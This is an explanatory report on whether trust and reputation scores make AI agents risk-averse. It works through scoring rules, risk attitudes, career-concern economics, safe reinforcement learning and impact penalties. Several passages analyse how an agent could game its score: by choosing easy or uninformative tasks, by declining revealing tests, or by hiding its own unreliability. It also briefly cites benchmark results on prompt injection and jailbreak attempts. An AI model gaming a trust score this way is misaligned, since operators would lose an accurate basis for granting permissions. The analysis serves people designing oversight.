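# Do trust scores make AI agents cautious? Instrumental risk aversion under reputation and trust scoring

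## What is a trust score, and how could it make an AI agent cautious?

A trust score is a number that an operator updates from an AI agent's record and uses to decide what the agent may do or which tasks it gets. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can edit code, move money, send messages or change databases as well as answer questions. Operators cannot watch every action, and a score is an easy way to decide how much freedom each agent should have. It may also give the agent a reason to be careful, because a bad record can lead to fewer permissions or tasks.

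In an invented example, an agent that maintains a company's customer database has a trust score of 710 out of 1,000 and has to move the records into a new format. It can rehearse the change on a copy first, which almost never goes wrong and earns 2 points. Or it can change the live data directly, which is quicker and earns 10 points nine times in ten, but one time in ten corrupts records and loses 40 points. The live change gains 5 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40), so an agent that wanted only the highest average score would skip the rehearsal. Now suppose the agent needs 700 points to keep its better tools. A failure would leave it with 670, and it would lose them. Whether the live change is still worth trying then depends on what the agent could have done with those tools, as well as on the points.

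### What the score controls

Software with such thresholds already exists. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced an open-source package that scores agents from 0 to 1,000, adjusts their privileges as the score changes, and includes a kill switch. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), a post by a Microsoft employee writing as mosiddi, lists the thresholds, which operators can change. At 900, an agent has full system access and can modify policies. At 700, it can coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools, and at 400 it has standard tools within an assigned scope. Below 400, it has read-only access in an isolated environment. New agents start at the bottom and gain access as their scores rise, but scores fall over time without good conduct to support them. A separate rule restricts an agent's capabilities whenever more than 1 percent of its actions violate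 policy. Neither post reports how agents behave under this system.

A broader design comes from Google DeepMind, where Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, proposed a framework for handing tasks to agents and to people. They distinguish reputation, the public record of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold that whoever hands out a task sets for that task. An agent with a fine reputation can therefore still fall short for a high-stakes job. (A "trust score" here means the number together with the thresholds attached to it.)

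Under a scheme called graduated authority, an agent with little trust works under mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while an agent with a high reputation works with minimal intervention. Delegators also use reputation to decide which agents to consider. An agent keeps its permissions only while it meets the required trust metrics. If its score drops suddenly, automatic circuit breakers immediately cancel its active access tokens across the whole delegation chain. In areas such as healthcare, even an agent with a good score gets access only for the length of one task, and sometimes only after a human approves.

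All this makes a good reputation valuable. Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents would have strong economic incentives to act reliably, because a damaged reputation would limit their future earnings. They tested no agents, and the market they describe mostly does not exist yet. They concede that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Some designs punish the agent directly as well as removing its permissions. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) describes a blockchain framework for networks of agents in which an agent with a score below a revocation threshold can have its cryptographic key banned or lose the computing credits it staked. The floor is the score at which an operator suspends an agent, or the lowest score the scale allows.

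### Three kinds of scoring rule

A scoring rule is the formula that turns recorded outcomes into changes in the trust score. The simplest kind adds and deducts points. For example, Nomotic's *Trust Model*, a vendor's documentation for its own governance product, describes a score from 0 to 1. A completed action adds 0.01 and an action that the system refuses to allow subtracts 0.05, so five completed actions offset one refusal. The vendor's reason for the imbalance is that one bad action can do disproportionate harm, which explains the ratio but is not evidence that it works. The deduction is also the same for every refused action, however much damage the action would have done. A designer who wanted the deduction to depend on the amount of harm could use a linear penalty, which is proportional to the recorded harm.

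Another kind of rule averages past successes. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agents that handle sensitive information, uses an agent's latest 100 operations to estimate the probability that it will act responsibly, and considers it for promotion if the estimate exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. If we assume that the estimate starts with no prior information about the agent, the formula is (successes + 1) / (operations + 2). One failure in 100 gives 100/102, or 0.980, which just passes. Two failures give 99/102, or 0.971, which does not. A single failure can therefore stop an agent near the threshold from being considered for promotion, and that failure counts against it until 100 newer operations have replaced it in the record.

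*Skillsets on the Chain* uses a running average in which old results fade gradually: the new score is a fraction ρ of the old score plus 1 − ρ of the latest result. With ρ at 0.9, an agent at 0.95 that scores zero on one task drops to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and it then needs eleven perfect tasks in a row to get back to where it was. (Again, the values are only an illustration.)

The remaining kind of trust score is a composite with a cap. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a project under an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, rates an agent's record on ten components from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted sum. The largest default weights, 0.15 each, go to whether the user's instruction survived tampering and whether the tools returned correct output. Security gets only 0.08. Such a sum can hide a serious failure. An agent with 95 on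 nine components and 20 on security would get 0.92 × 95 + 0.08 × 20 = 89. AgentAudit therefore caps the composite at 30 if security, faithfulness to tool output or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower.

The cap noticeably affects the results. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 90 or more on seven of nine tasks but was capped at 30 on the other two: an email task with malicious instructions hidden in the text, and an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. Its mean score was 80.6 across all nine tasks and 95 across the seven uncapped ones.

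There are good reasons not to rely on those numbers. Nag and colleagues ran each model only once per task, and their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the five models under test and scored highest. The composite score also sometimes disagrees with the framework's own labels. On the email task, Claude Sonnet 5 got 91 points with the label "unsafe compliance", while GPT-5 got 30 with the label "safe by incompetence". More importantly for this question, AgentAudit scores a run after it has ended and sets no permissions, so the models had nothing to gain or lose. It therefore shows how to build a scoring rule, but not how an agent would respond to one.

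### Two meanings of "low-risk"

People who build these systems and people who study decisions use "risk" differently. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agent systems, an action can go ahead only if its risk is below the current level of trust. That risk is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could cascade. A low-risk action is therefore one that cannot do much damage. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* instead describes a risk-averse agent as one that disfavours bets with high variance in their possible outcomes. By that definition, an action with predictable results is low-risk even if those results are harmful.

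We can distinguish the meanings of "cautious" using two quantities, expected harm and spread. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Spread is how widely an action's possible outcomes differ, regardless of their average. Suppose one way of handling an account costs the customer $100 every time, and another costs nothing 99 times in 100 and $5,000 once. The first method has an expected harm of $100 and no spread, while the second has an expected harm of $50 and a wide spread. An agent that avoids spread will pick the first method, even though it does twice as much harm on average.

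In the database example, the rehearsal is low-risk in both senses. Everyday cases are often like that, which is probably why the two meanings are easily confused. But a scoring rule can discourage one kind of risk without discouraging the other, so the claim "The score makes the agent choose low-risk actions" may be true in one sense and false in the other.

### Three attitudes to risk

An agent's attitude to risk, in the sense of spread in the possible outcomes, depends on the shape of the curve that plots how much it values each amount of something, such as money. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay in favour of training AI systems to dislike risk, gives the example of a choice between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, which is worth $50 on average. Between options with the same average, a risk-averse agent prefers less spread, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent, and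 a risk-seeking agent prefers more. The table works through the example for one simple curve of each shape. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble.

| Attitude | Shape of the curve | Curve used here | Certainty equivalent | Offered $40 for sure | Offered $60 for sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | Concave (each extra dollar adds less) | Square root of the amount | $25 | Takes the $40 | Takes the $60 |
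| Risk-neutral | Straight | The amount itself | $50 | Gambles | Takes the $60 |
| Risk-seeking | Convex (each extra dollar adds more) | Square of the amount | About $71 | Gambles | Gambles |

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured certainty equivalents in language models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. In one test, they had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57, which is clearly risk-averse, and GPT-5.6's was 9.49, which they count as risk-neutral. Across their tests, newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and refused at very high rates.

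The bets all had even odds, and the researchers warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. If the trend does carry over, many agents will have little risk aversion of their own, and any caution will have to come from what they stand to lose.

### Caution for the sake of the score

Mikaelson and colleagues also point out that someone who takes a small certain sum over a chance at a much larger one may dislike uncertainty or may have no use for the larger sum.

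Risk aversion under a trust score can likewise be terminal or instrumental. It is terminal if the agent avoids risk because of the shape of its own final preferences, and instrumental if the agent avoids risk because of what it would lose if its score fell. *Risk-Averse AIs* illustrates the distinction with an AI that ultimately wants only paperclips. The AI has one utility curve for paperclips and another for dollars, and the dollar curve follows from the paperclip curve and what dollars can buy. If we replace dollars with score points, the second curve shows how much of what the agent ultimately wants it can expect to get at each level of the score, which is the value of the score to the agent.

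Suppose the agent with 710 points wants only to complete tasks and values two tasks exactly twice as much as one. Suppose also that it can expect to complete 50 tasks next month if its score stays above 700 and 20 if it falls below. It can then expect 50 tasks if it rehearses the change, and 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47 if it makes the change live. So it rehearses, even though this lowers its average score by 3 points. The agent is risk-neutral about tasks, so its caution comes entirely from the threshold.

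In this report, "instrumental" describes why an agent avoids a risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses the word differently, to describe why people should care which risk attitude an AI has. It calls risk attitudes instrumental when they matter only because they produce good outcomes, as with an off-the-shelf tool, and intrinsic when the AI represents a particular user and ought to take risks as that user would.

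### What has to be true of the agent

The argument needs an agent that knows the rule, plans ahead, and wants something that the score can buy.

If an agent has worked out that one refusal undoes several successes, it can act on that without knowing the exact figures. But an operator can run a scoring system without telling the agent, and a penalty the agent doesn't suspect exists gives it no reason to hold back.

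Planning ahead matters because the benefits of a score come later, and with AI systems it is not always clear who receives them. A score may belong to an agent's registered identity, while the copy of the model that makes a given choice stops running when the task ends. *Risk-Averse AIs* raises this problem about paying AIs. One copy might care about money that goes to other copies of the same model as much as about its own, or not at all. The same must be true of trust scores. A copy that doesn't care about later copies has no reason to protect a score that only they will use.

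The agent will often want something the score provides, because more permissions and better tasks are useful for many goals. The exception is an agent that cares only about finishing its current task, since future permissions are worth nothing to it. An agent may also want things that no score can provide. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives this as a reason to pay AIs in real resources instead of points, because an AI that cares about points may also care about other things and may take large risks to get them.

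When one of these conditions fails, the score can still limit damage. Microsoft's toolkit blocks an agent with 500 points from an operation that requires 700, regardless of the agent's information or goals. But the score no longer gives the agent an incentive to be cautious, so it takes the same risks as before, with fewer tools, until its record leads to further restrictions.

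## Should an agent that knows the scoring rule prefer low-risk actions?

Under many scoring rules, an agent that knows the rule should prefer low-risk actions, but having a score to protect is not enough reason to do so. The agent can work out how an action would change its score on average, and how much a higher or lower score is worth to it. A low-risk action may be better for the average score if the rule punishes failure heavily. It may also be better if losing points would hurt the agent more than gaining the same number would help. If neither is true, the agent usually gains nothing by being careful.

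### The break-even probability

Suppose a success adds g points, a failure deducts l points, and the agent can decline the action without changing its score. An action that succeeds with probability p then changes the score by pg − (1 − p)l on average. This average change is positive only if p is greater than the break-even probability, l/(g + l). If a success adds 1 point and a failure deducts 4, the break-even probability is 80 percent. An action with a 90 percent chance of success then gains half a point on average (0.9 − 0.4), and one with a 70 percent chance loses half a point (0.7 − 1.2).

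The agent can often earn points from a safe alternative instead of doing nothing. If that alternative earns c points for certain, the threshold rises to (l + c)/(g + l). In the database example, the threshold for the live change is (40 + 2)/(10 + 40), or 84 percent, so a change that works 90 percent of the time still has the higher expected score.

A penalty for wrong answers does not always make caution worthwhile. *To Guess or Not to Guess*, a paper on multiple-choice tests, examines scoring formulas that make a random guess worth the same on average as a blank. With four options, this means deducting a third of a point for a wrong answer (1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0). The instructions for such tests typically discourage guessing, but a test taker can never raise their expected score by leaving a question blank, because even a blind guess has the 25 percent chance of being right that is needed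 to break even.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most benchmarks reward bluffing because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The break-even probability is then zero, so a model should always guess. The paper proposes adding a confidence target t to the instructions for each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which sets the break-even probability at t. The penalty is 4 points for a target of 80 percent and 9 points for a target of 90 percent. The instructions have to state the target because how confident a model should be before answering depends on the penalty.

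Even a model that knows the rule may not act on it. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six 2024 models multiple-choice questions along with the scoring rule, and let them refuse for zero points. One rule gave 1 point for a right answer and took off 4 for a wrong one. Under that rule, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged −1.42 points per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without the rule in its prompt and −1.41 with it. Refusing every question would have scored zero. When the researchers replaced the questions with simple gambles, the models refused nearly all the unfavourable ones. So they could apply the rule, but not while also answering a question and judging how likely they were to be right. Newer models may well be better at this.

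He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to adjust how often they abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt. Earlier attempts had produced models that abstained about equally often whatever the target was, and He and colleagues traced this to how the training method scales rewards. The method has a model answer each question several times, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. This division removes the information about how bad a mistake is. If half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, for example, each wrong answer comes out at −1 whether the penalty was 1 point or 9.

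He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the rewards for the highest targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The model became more cautious as the rule became harsher, but not cautious enough to meet the 90 percent target.

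### How much the points are worth

The break-even probability is enough to determine which action the agent should prefer only if every point is worth the same to the agent. Let V(s) be the value of a score s to the agent. If V is linear, only the average number of points matters. If V is concave, the agent loses more value from a fall in score than it gains from an equal rise.

Suppose V(s) = √s and an agent has a score of 64, which has a value of 8. An action is equally likely to raise the score to 100 or lower it to 28, so the average score stays at 64. But the average value falls to (10 + 5.29)/2, or about 7.65, the same value as a guaranteed score of about 58.5. The agent would therefore give up as much as about 5.5 points to avoid a gamble that leaves its average score unchanged. The gamble would be worth taking only if its chance of success were above about 57.5 percent.

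How strongly the agent avoids a gamble depends heavily on the gamble's size. By a standard approximation, the number of points an agent would give up to avoid a small gamble is half the variance of the outcomes, multiplied by the curvature of V relative to its slope. For the square root, this is the variance divided by 4s. The gamble between 28 and 100 has a variance of 36², or 1,296, which gives 5.1 points, close to the exact 5.5. An action that earns 1 point 80 percent of the time and otherwise loses 4 has a variance of only 4. The agent would give up about 0.016 points to avoid it, and its break-even probability rises only from 80 to 80.3 percent.

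Over such short distances a smooth curve is almost straight. If an agent with this curve is careful about everyday actions, nearly all of its caution comes from the 4-point penalty. The curve matters mainly when a single action can change the score by a large amount.

### What makes the curve concave

The square root is only an example, but several common features of trust scores would give the curve a similar shape. The simplest is a ceiling, such as the maximum of 100 on the composite score that Nag and colleagues use. An agent at 98 with an even chance of gaining or losing 10 points would end up at 100 or 88, an average loss of 4 points. The same bet would be fair at a score well below the ceiling.

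Higher permissions may also be less useful than basic ones. In *SoK*, riskier actions need more trust. Actions within a single user's session count as low-risk, and those that can affect critical infrastructure count as high-risk. An agent that does mostly routine work will therefore get most of what it needs from a moderate score. Suppose the first 400 points let an agent do 60 of the 100 tasks it might meet in a month, the next 300 add 25 tasks, and the next 200 add 7. Each 100 points then adds 15 tasks at first, about 8 in the middle and 3.5 near the top. The value of a score is concave overall, but permissions come in steps, so an agent just below a step may have good reason to take a risk to reach it.

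Trust may also be slow to rebuild. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people's trust in automation can be fragile, and that they may quickly withdraw it after an unexpected error. Suppose a success earns 10 points that fade after a week, while a failure loses 10 points that take four weeks to win back. If a point is worth the same in every week, the loss from a failure is four times the gain from a success. The agent needs an 80 percent chance of success to break even, even though the rule adds and deducts the same number of points. This asymmetry creates a kink at the agent's current score, so it affects small gambles as well as large ones, unlike a smooth curve.

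The threat of suspension matters most to an agent that expects to complete many more tasks. Suppose a shortcut lets an agent finish one extra task but carries a 1 percent risk of suspension. If the agent expects to complete 50 more tasks, it loses half a task on average by taking that risk, so the shortcut is worth taking. If it expects to complete 500, it would lose five tasks on average, which is more than the shortcut gains. An agent already close to suspension has much less to lose and may do better by taking risks.

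### When the score is a correct estimate

The main objection is that an agent can't raise a correct score on average by choosing safe actions. Suppose an operator estimates how often an agent succeeds using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A common way to do this is with a beta distribution, which is described by two counts. Beta(8, 2) stands for 8 successes and 2 failures, including any that represent the operator's initial assumptions. Its mean, which we can use as the trust score, is 8/10, or 0.80.

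Another success makes the record Beta(9, 2) and raises the score to 9/11, or 0.818. A failure makes it Beta(8, 3) and lowers the score to 8/11, or 0.727. The operator estimates the chance of success at 80 percent, so the expected score after the task is 0.8 × 0.818 + 0.2 × 0.727 = 0.80, the same as the current score. Any correct Bayesian estimate has this property, which mathematicians call being a martingale. If the operator could expect the next evidence to raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

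A failure lowers this score four times as much as a success raises it, just as under the rule of 1 point up and 4 down, but an agent that succeeds four times in five still breaks even on average. With a beta score, the break-even probability of success always equals the current score, whereas a fixed rule has the same break-even probability for every agent. Under the fixed rule, an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time gains an average of 0.75 points per task. One that succeeds 60 percent of the time loses an average of 1 point per task, and could protect its score by doing nothing.

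A correct score must also account for the difficulty of each task. *Risk Dynamics*, an undated web page about delegating work to AI agents, describes a model with two types of agent. A trustworthy agent produces a good outcome 95 percent of the time, and an untrustworthy one 30 percent of the time. The score is the probability that the agent is trustworthy. The table compares a task with these success rates to an invented easy task, for an agent whose score starts at 0.50.

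| Task | Trustworthy agent succeeds | Untrustworthy agent succeeds | Score after success | Score after failure | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | 95% | 30% | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Easy | 99% | 97% | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The expected score is 0.50 for both tasks. A success on the easy task barely raises the agent's score, because almost any agent would have succeeded. An agent that chooses the easy task mostly avoids a large fall but gives up the chance of a large rise.

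The result changes if the scoring rule ignores difficulty. Suppose the agent with a Beta(8, 2) record finds a task it has a 95 percent chance of completing, and the operator counts it like any other. The expected score is 0.95 × 0.818 + 0.05 × 0.727, or about 0.814. The agent gains 0.014 on average without becoming more reliable, and if it chose only such tasks, its score would drift towards 0.95. An agent that knows the rule can exploit this flaw in the score's design.

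An agent may also know more about its own reliability than the operator does. In the two-type model, both types of agent expect a score of about 0.50 after the easy task. After the revealing task, an agent that knows it is trustworthy expects about 0.73, while one that knows it is untrustworthy expects about 0.27. The untrustworthy agent should therefore choose the easy task and the trustworthy agent should choose the revealing one. An operator that realised this could treat the choice of an easy task as evidence against the agent, which would make that choice less useful for hiding untrustworthiness.

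An agent that knows the scoring rule therefore has reason to be cautious only if its value curve is concave, the points penalize failure more than its record justifies, or it has private knowledge it can exploit.

### Career concerns

Economists developed this reasoning to explain how people manage their careers. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999, first circulated in 1982) models a worker whose employers gradually learn about his ability by watching his performance. His contract does not tie his pay to his results, but his wage in each period depends on how much employers expect him to produce, and they expect more from someone with a good record. Holmstrom called this link between present performance and future wages an "implicit contract". A trust score similarly links an agent's present record to its future permissions.

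In the simplest version of the model, output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. Suppose they expect 5 units of effort from a manager. If he produces 15 units, they attribute the other 10 to ability and luck. If he secretly puts in only 4 units of effort, he produces 14 and they underestimate his ability. He therefore has a reason to keep working, even though the effort employers expect doesn't raise their estimate of his ability.

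A manager choosing between a safe and a risky project can't improve his reputation on average by picking either one if employers know which he chose and he knows no more about his ability than they do. But a project that reveals his ability makes his future wage less certain. If he is risk-averse about income and gets no share of the profits, he may avoid the project even when it would be good for the firm. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) credits a 1986 paper by Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa with showing that concern for reputation can discourage such investments.

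Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, sets out when career concerns alone produce caution. He assumes that the safe action reveals nothing about the expert and that successes and failures are equally likely to stay on the record. Let V be the value of a given reputation. Since the expected reputation is the same after either action, the value of the risky action minus that of the safe one is roughly half the variance of the new reputation multiplied by V″, the curvature of V. The risky action is therefore worth less than the safe one if V is concave, more if V is convex, and the same if V is a straight line.

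Lukyanov also claims that the curvature determines whether experts become more or less willing to take risks as their reputation improves, but his proof doesn't establish this. With a concave curve, the disadvantage of a risky action can shrink as an expert's reputation approaches certainty, because there is little left to learn about the expert.

*Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) uses a curve in which a reputation p is worth 2p − p², so the expected loss from an evaluation equals the variance of the change in reputation. For the agent in the table, the expected loss would be about 0.113 for the revealing task, or 15 percent of the value of its current score, and about 0.001 for the easy task.

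Lashkery and Lukyanov model an adviser who warns that a project may need unusually intensive work. If a worker tries the standard procedure anyway, the result shows whether the warning was right. The intensive procedure costs more and protects the project, but it seldom produces evidence about the adviser. In the equilibrium they construct, the adviser first accepts a test of her warning. Once her reputation has improved, she withholds the next project, so the incoming worker has no chance to learn the standard procedure from a predecessor. When she starts recommending projects again, that worker chooses the intensive procedure, and she avoids another revealing test. Lashkery and Lukyanov use a numerical example to prove that this can happen, not to estimate how real firms behave.

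In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, an expert can avoid evaluation and keep her income from routine work by withholding the certificate that a client needs to start a project. She may withhold certificates permanently if her value of income is concave, but if it is linear or convex, she releases every certificate that a client would use. They also found that making effort easier for clients can stop the expert from advising them. Clients then try harder, so a failure is harder to blame on poor execution and does more damage to her reputation.

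An AI agent could likewise protect its score by declining revealing tasks, if the operator lets it decline them without penalty. Microsoft's toolkit makes this harder because its scores decay gradually.

The experts in these two advice models are cautious because they dislike uncertain income. An AI agent may not share that dislike, but the risk of suspension can also make it cautious. Lukyanov's model allows for this by giving each outcome a probability that the relationship continues. Suppose the agent with a Beta(8, 2) record has a value that rises linearly with its score, and the operator suspends it half the time after a failure. If suspension is worth nothing to the agent, a task that tests it is worth 0.8 × 0.818 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.727, or about 0.73. A task that reveals nothing is worth 0.80. The agent should therefore choose the uninformative task, even though the score is a correct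 estimate and each point is worth the same, because after a failure it can lose all its future work as well as a few points.

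## What happens to a risk-seeking agent when penalties are linear?

A risk-seeking agent under a linear penalty will usually end up with a low score, because it accepts gambles that tend to earn fewer points on average than safer actions. But the penalty doesn't discourage gambling itself, because it deducts the same amount on average for a small, certain harm as for a small chance of a disaster with the same expected harm. Given that choice, a risk-seeking agent will risk the disaster.

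### Linear and quadratic penalties

Suppose a rule deducts 1 point for each unit of recorded harm. An action that always does 1 unit of harm lowers the score by 1 point. An action with a 1 percent chance of doing 100 units lowers it by 0.01 × 100 = 1 point on average, so a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent between the two. An agent with 300 points that values a score at its square, like the risk-seeking agent in the earlier table, would prefer the second action. The first leaves it with a value of 299², or 89,401, while the second leaves it with an expected value of 0.99 × 300² + 0.01 × 200², or 89,500.

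A quadratic penalty deducts the square of the harm. It still deducts 1 point for the certain harm, but it now deducts 0.01 × 100² = 100 points on average for the gamble. The average squared harm equals the square of the average harm plus the variance, here 1 + 99. For the same average harm, the average quadratic penalty therefore rises with the variance, while the average linear penalty stays the same.

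An agent with 300 points can't lose the 10,000 points that the quadratic rule would deduct for a disaster, so a designer would have to scale the deductions down. Dividing them by 100 brings the deduction for a disaster back to 100 points, but reduces the deduction for 1 unit of harm to 0.01 points. An agent could then do 100 small harms and lose only 1 point, whereas the linear rule would deduct 100. A designer could avoid this by adding the linear penalty to the scaled quadratic penalty. The agent would then lose 1.01 points for 1 unit of harm and 200 points for 100 units, and the risk-seeking agent in the example would choose the certain harm.

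It also matters whether the rule squares each harm or the running total. If it squares each harm, the agent loses 10 points for ten harms of 1 unit and 100 points for one harm of 10 units. If it squares the total, the agent loses 100 points in both cases, and another 21 (11² − 10²) for the next unit of harm. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that rewards based only on the current step can't express the standard risk-averse preferences over a total, including quadratic ones. A trust score doesn't have this limitation if the size of each deduction can depend on the agent's record.

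### Linear penalties in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have run into the same problem. They train an agent by trial and error to maximise reward while keeping its unsafe behaviour, measured as a "cost", within a limit. Most methods apply the limit to the average cost per episode (one complete run of the task). Lagrangian methods, for example, subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, so the penalty is linear at any given moment, and they raise the multiple when the average cost exceeds the limit.

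In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe an agent that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. A Lagrangian method would treat it exactly like an agent that incurs a cost of 10 every time. Tetteh and Fleming distinguish such agents by measuring the average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes, which is 100 for the first agent and 10 for the second.

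In tests of five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Averages only partly hid these overruns, because eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task were also over budget on average. The exception had an average cost of 19, but its worst episodes averaged 139, and it completed little of its task.

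Stricter penalties, including some aimed at the worst episodes, did not fix this on navigation tasks with many hazards. As the penalties grew, the agents earned almost no reward, and their worst episodes still reached more than five times the budget. On two simulated locomotion tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget with little loss of performance. One was an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differed because of how often an agent can complete an episode that is both safe and productive. If they are right, changing the shape of a penalty will not help much when the agent has no safe way to do its job.

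*SteinGate* (2026) replaces the average cost in the constraint with the average of a nonlinear function of each episode's total cost, so that an agent can't offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. *BCPPO* (2026) keeps the limit on average cost and adds a penalty for actions on which several cost predictors give different estimates. This penalty discourages actions whose cost is hard to predict, but it doesn't measure how likely a disaster is.

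### Linear penalties in impact measures

Impact measures are penalties for changing the world more than a task requires. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), these penalties are meant to be proportional to the size of the impact. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) write the agent's overall goal as U = u − μR, where u is its success at the task, R is its impact and μ is the weight given to impact. An agent with this goal might accept a huge impact in exchange for a huge gain, so Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u. If u must stay between 0 and 1, and μ is 0.1, no gain can justify an impact greater than 10. A trust score could similarly cap the points an agent can earn from one action.

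Attainable utility preservation, another impact measure, penalizes an action by λ times the change it causes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method provides no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will violate a safety limit. An operator who sets a linear penalty has the same difficulty, because the penalty per unit of harm doesn't directly indicate how often harm will happen.

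Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested several nonlinear penalties in four small grid worlds. In one, an agent delivers bottles and may drop and break them on the way. One of their rules left the reward for the task linear and squared the penalty for side effects. No rule clearly performed best, and the results of the squared rule varied a lot when they rescaled the rewards.

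Their experiment is a poor test of whether squaring deters rare disasters, because they squared the agent's estimate of its average future penalty. A certain harm of 1 and a 1 percent chance of 100 have the same average, so squaring it gives 1 in both cases. To penalise the gamble more heavily, a rule has to square each possible harm before averaging.

### Why the gambler falls behind

Suppose an agent can repeatedly choose between a safe action that always earns 1 point and a gamble that earns 3 points 60 percent of the time and loses 4 points otherwise. The gamble earns 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 points on average. An agent that maximizes its average score would therefore always choose the safe action.

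| Number of actions | Safe agent's total | Gambler's average total | Standard deviation of gambler's total | Chance that the gambler is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 10.8 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 34.3 | About 1% |

The gambler is more likely than not to be ahead after one action, but has almost no chance of being ahead after 100. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of actions, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 actions, the gap is 80 points and the standard deviation is 34.3. The gambler needs at least 72 wins to catch up, but wins 60 on average. It also has about a 30 percent chance of finishing with fewer points than it started with.

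The gambler falls behind because its average is lower, not because its results vary more. If the gamble succeeded five times in seven, the gambler would average 1 point per action, the same as the safe agent. After 100 actions, its total would still typically be about 32 points above or below 100, but it would be ahead of the safe agent about half the time.

Only a strongly risk-seeking agent would choose the original gamble. The agent that values a score at its square would still prefer the safe action if it had 300 points, because the safe action is worth 301², or 90,601, while the gamble is worth 90,132 on average. The value of the score would have to double about every four and a half points before the gamble became attractive. A linear rule can therefore deter a mildly risk-seeking agent when the safe action has a clearly higher average score, even though the rule doesn't penalize spread.

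Repetition wouldn't necessarily deter an agent with such a steep curve. It could know that it will almost certainly fall behind and still think the tiny chance of a total near 300 is worth it. That wouldn't be a mistake by its own standards, but its score will probably be low, so the operator will probably give it fewer permissions.

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) reached a similar conclusion about criminals. If offenders like risk, they will accept a lower income from crime, at the margin, than they could earn from less risky legal work. That crime "does not pay" then follows from their attitude to risk and is not directly related to how efficient the police are.

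### Suspension at zero

The gambler may not get to take 100 actions if the operator suspends it when its score reaches zero. Suppose an agent starts with 10 points and makes a series of bets, each of which it wins with probability p = 0.6, gaining 1 point, or loses with probability q = 0.4, losing 1 point. It gains 0.2 points per bet on average, but a run of early losses could still get it suspended.

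*Teaching a university course on the mathematics of gambling* (Ethier and Hoppe, 2019) describes an argument by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre that gives this probability. The agent's points are represented as a stack of chips, each with an artificial value. If x = q/p, which is 2/3 here, the bottom chip is worth x, the next x², and so on, so each chip is worth two-thirds as much as the one below it.

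An agent with k chips bets its top chip, worth xᵏ, to win another worth xᵏ⁺¹. Its average gain in artificial value, p × xᵏ⁺¹, equals its average loss, q × xᵏ, because px = q. The stack's artificial value therefore stays the same on average, although the number of chips tends to grow.

If there is no maximum score, all the chips the agent could ever win are worth x + x² + x³ + … = x/(1 − x), or 2. In the long run, the agent either loses all its chips and the value falls to 0, or keeps winning more and the value approaches 2. The ten chips it starts with are worth 2(1 − x¹⁰). For the average to stay the same, the agent's chance of avoiding suspension must be 1 − x¹⁰, so its chance of ever being suspended is x¹⁰ = (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 percent.

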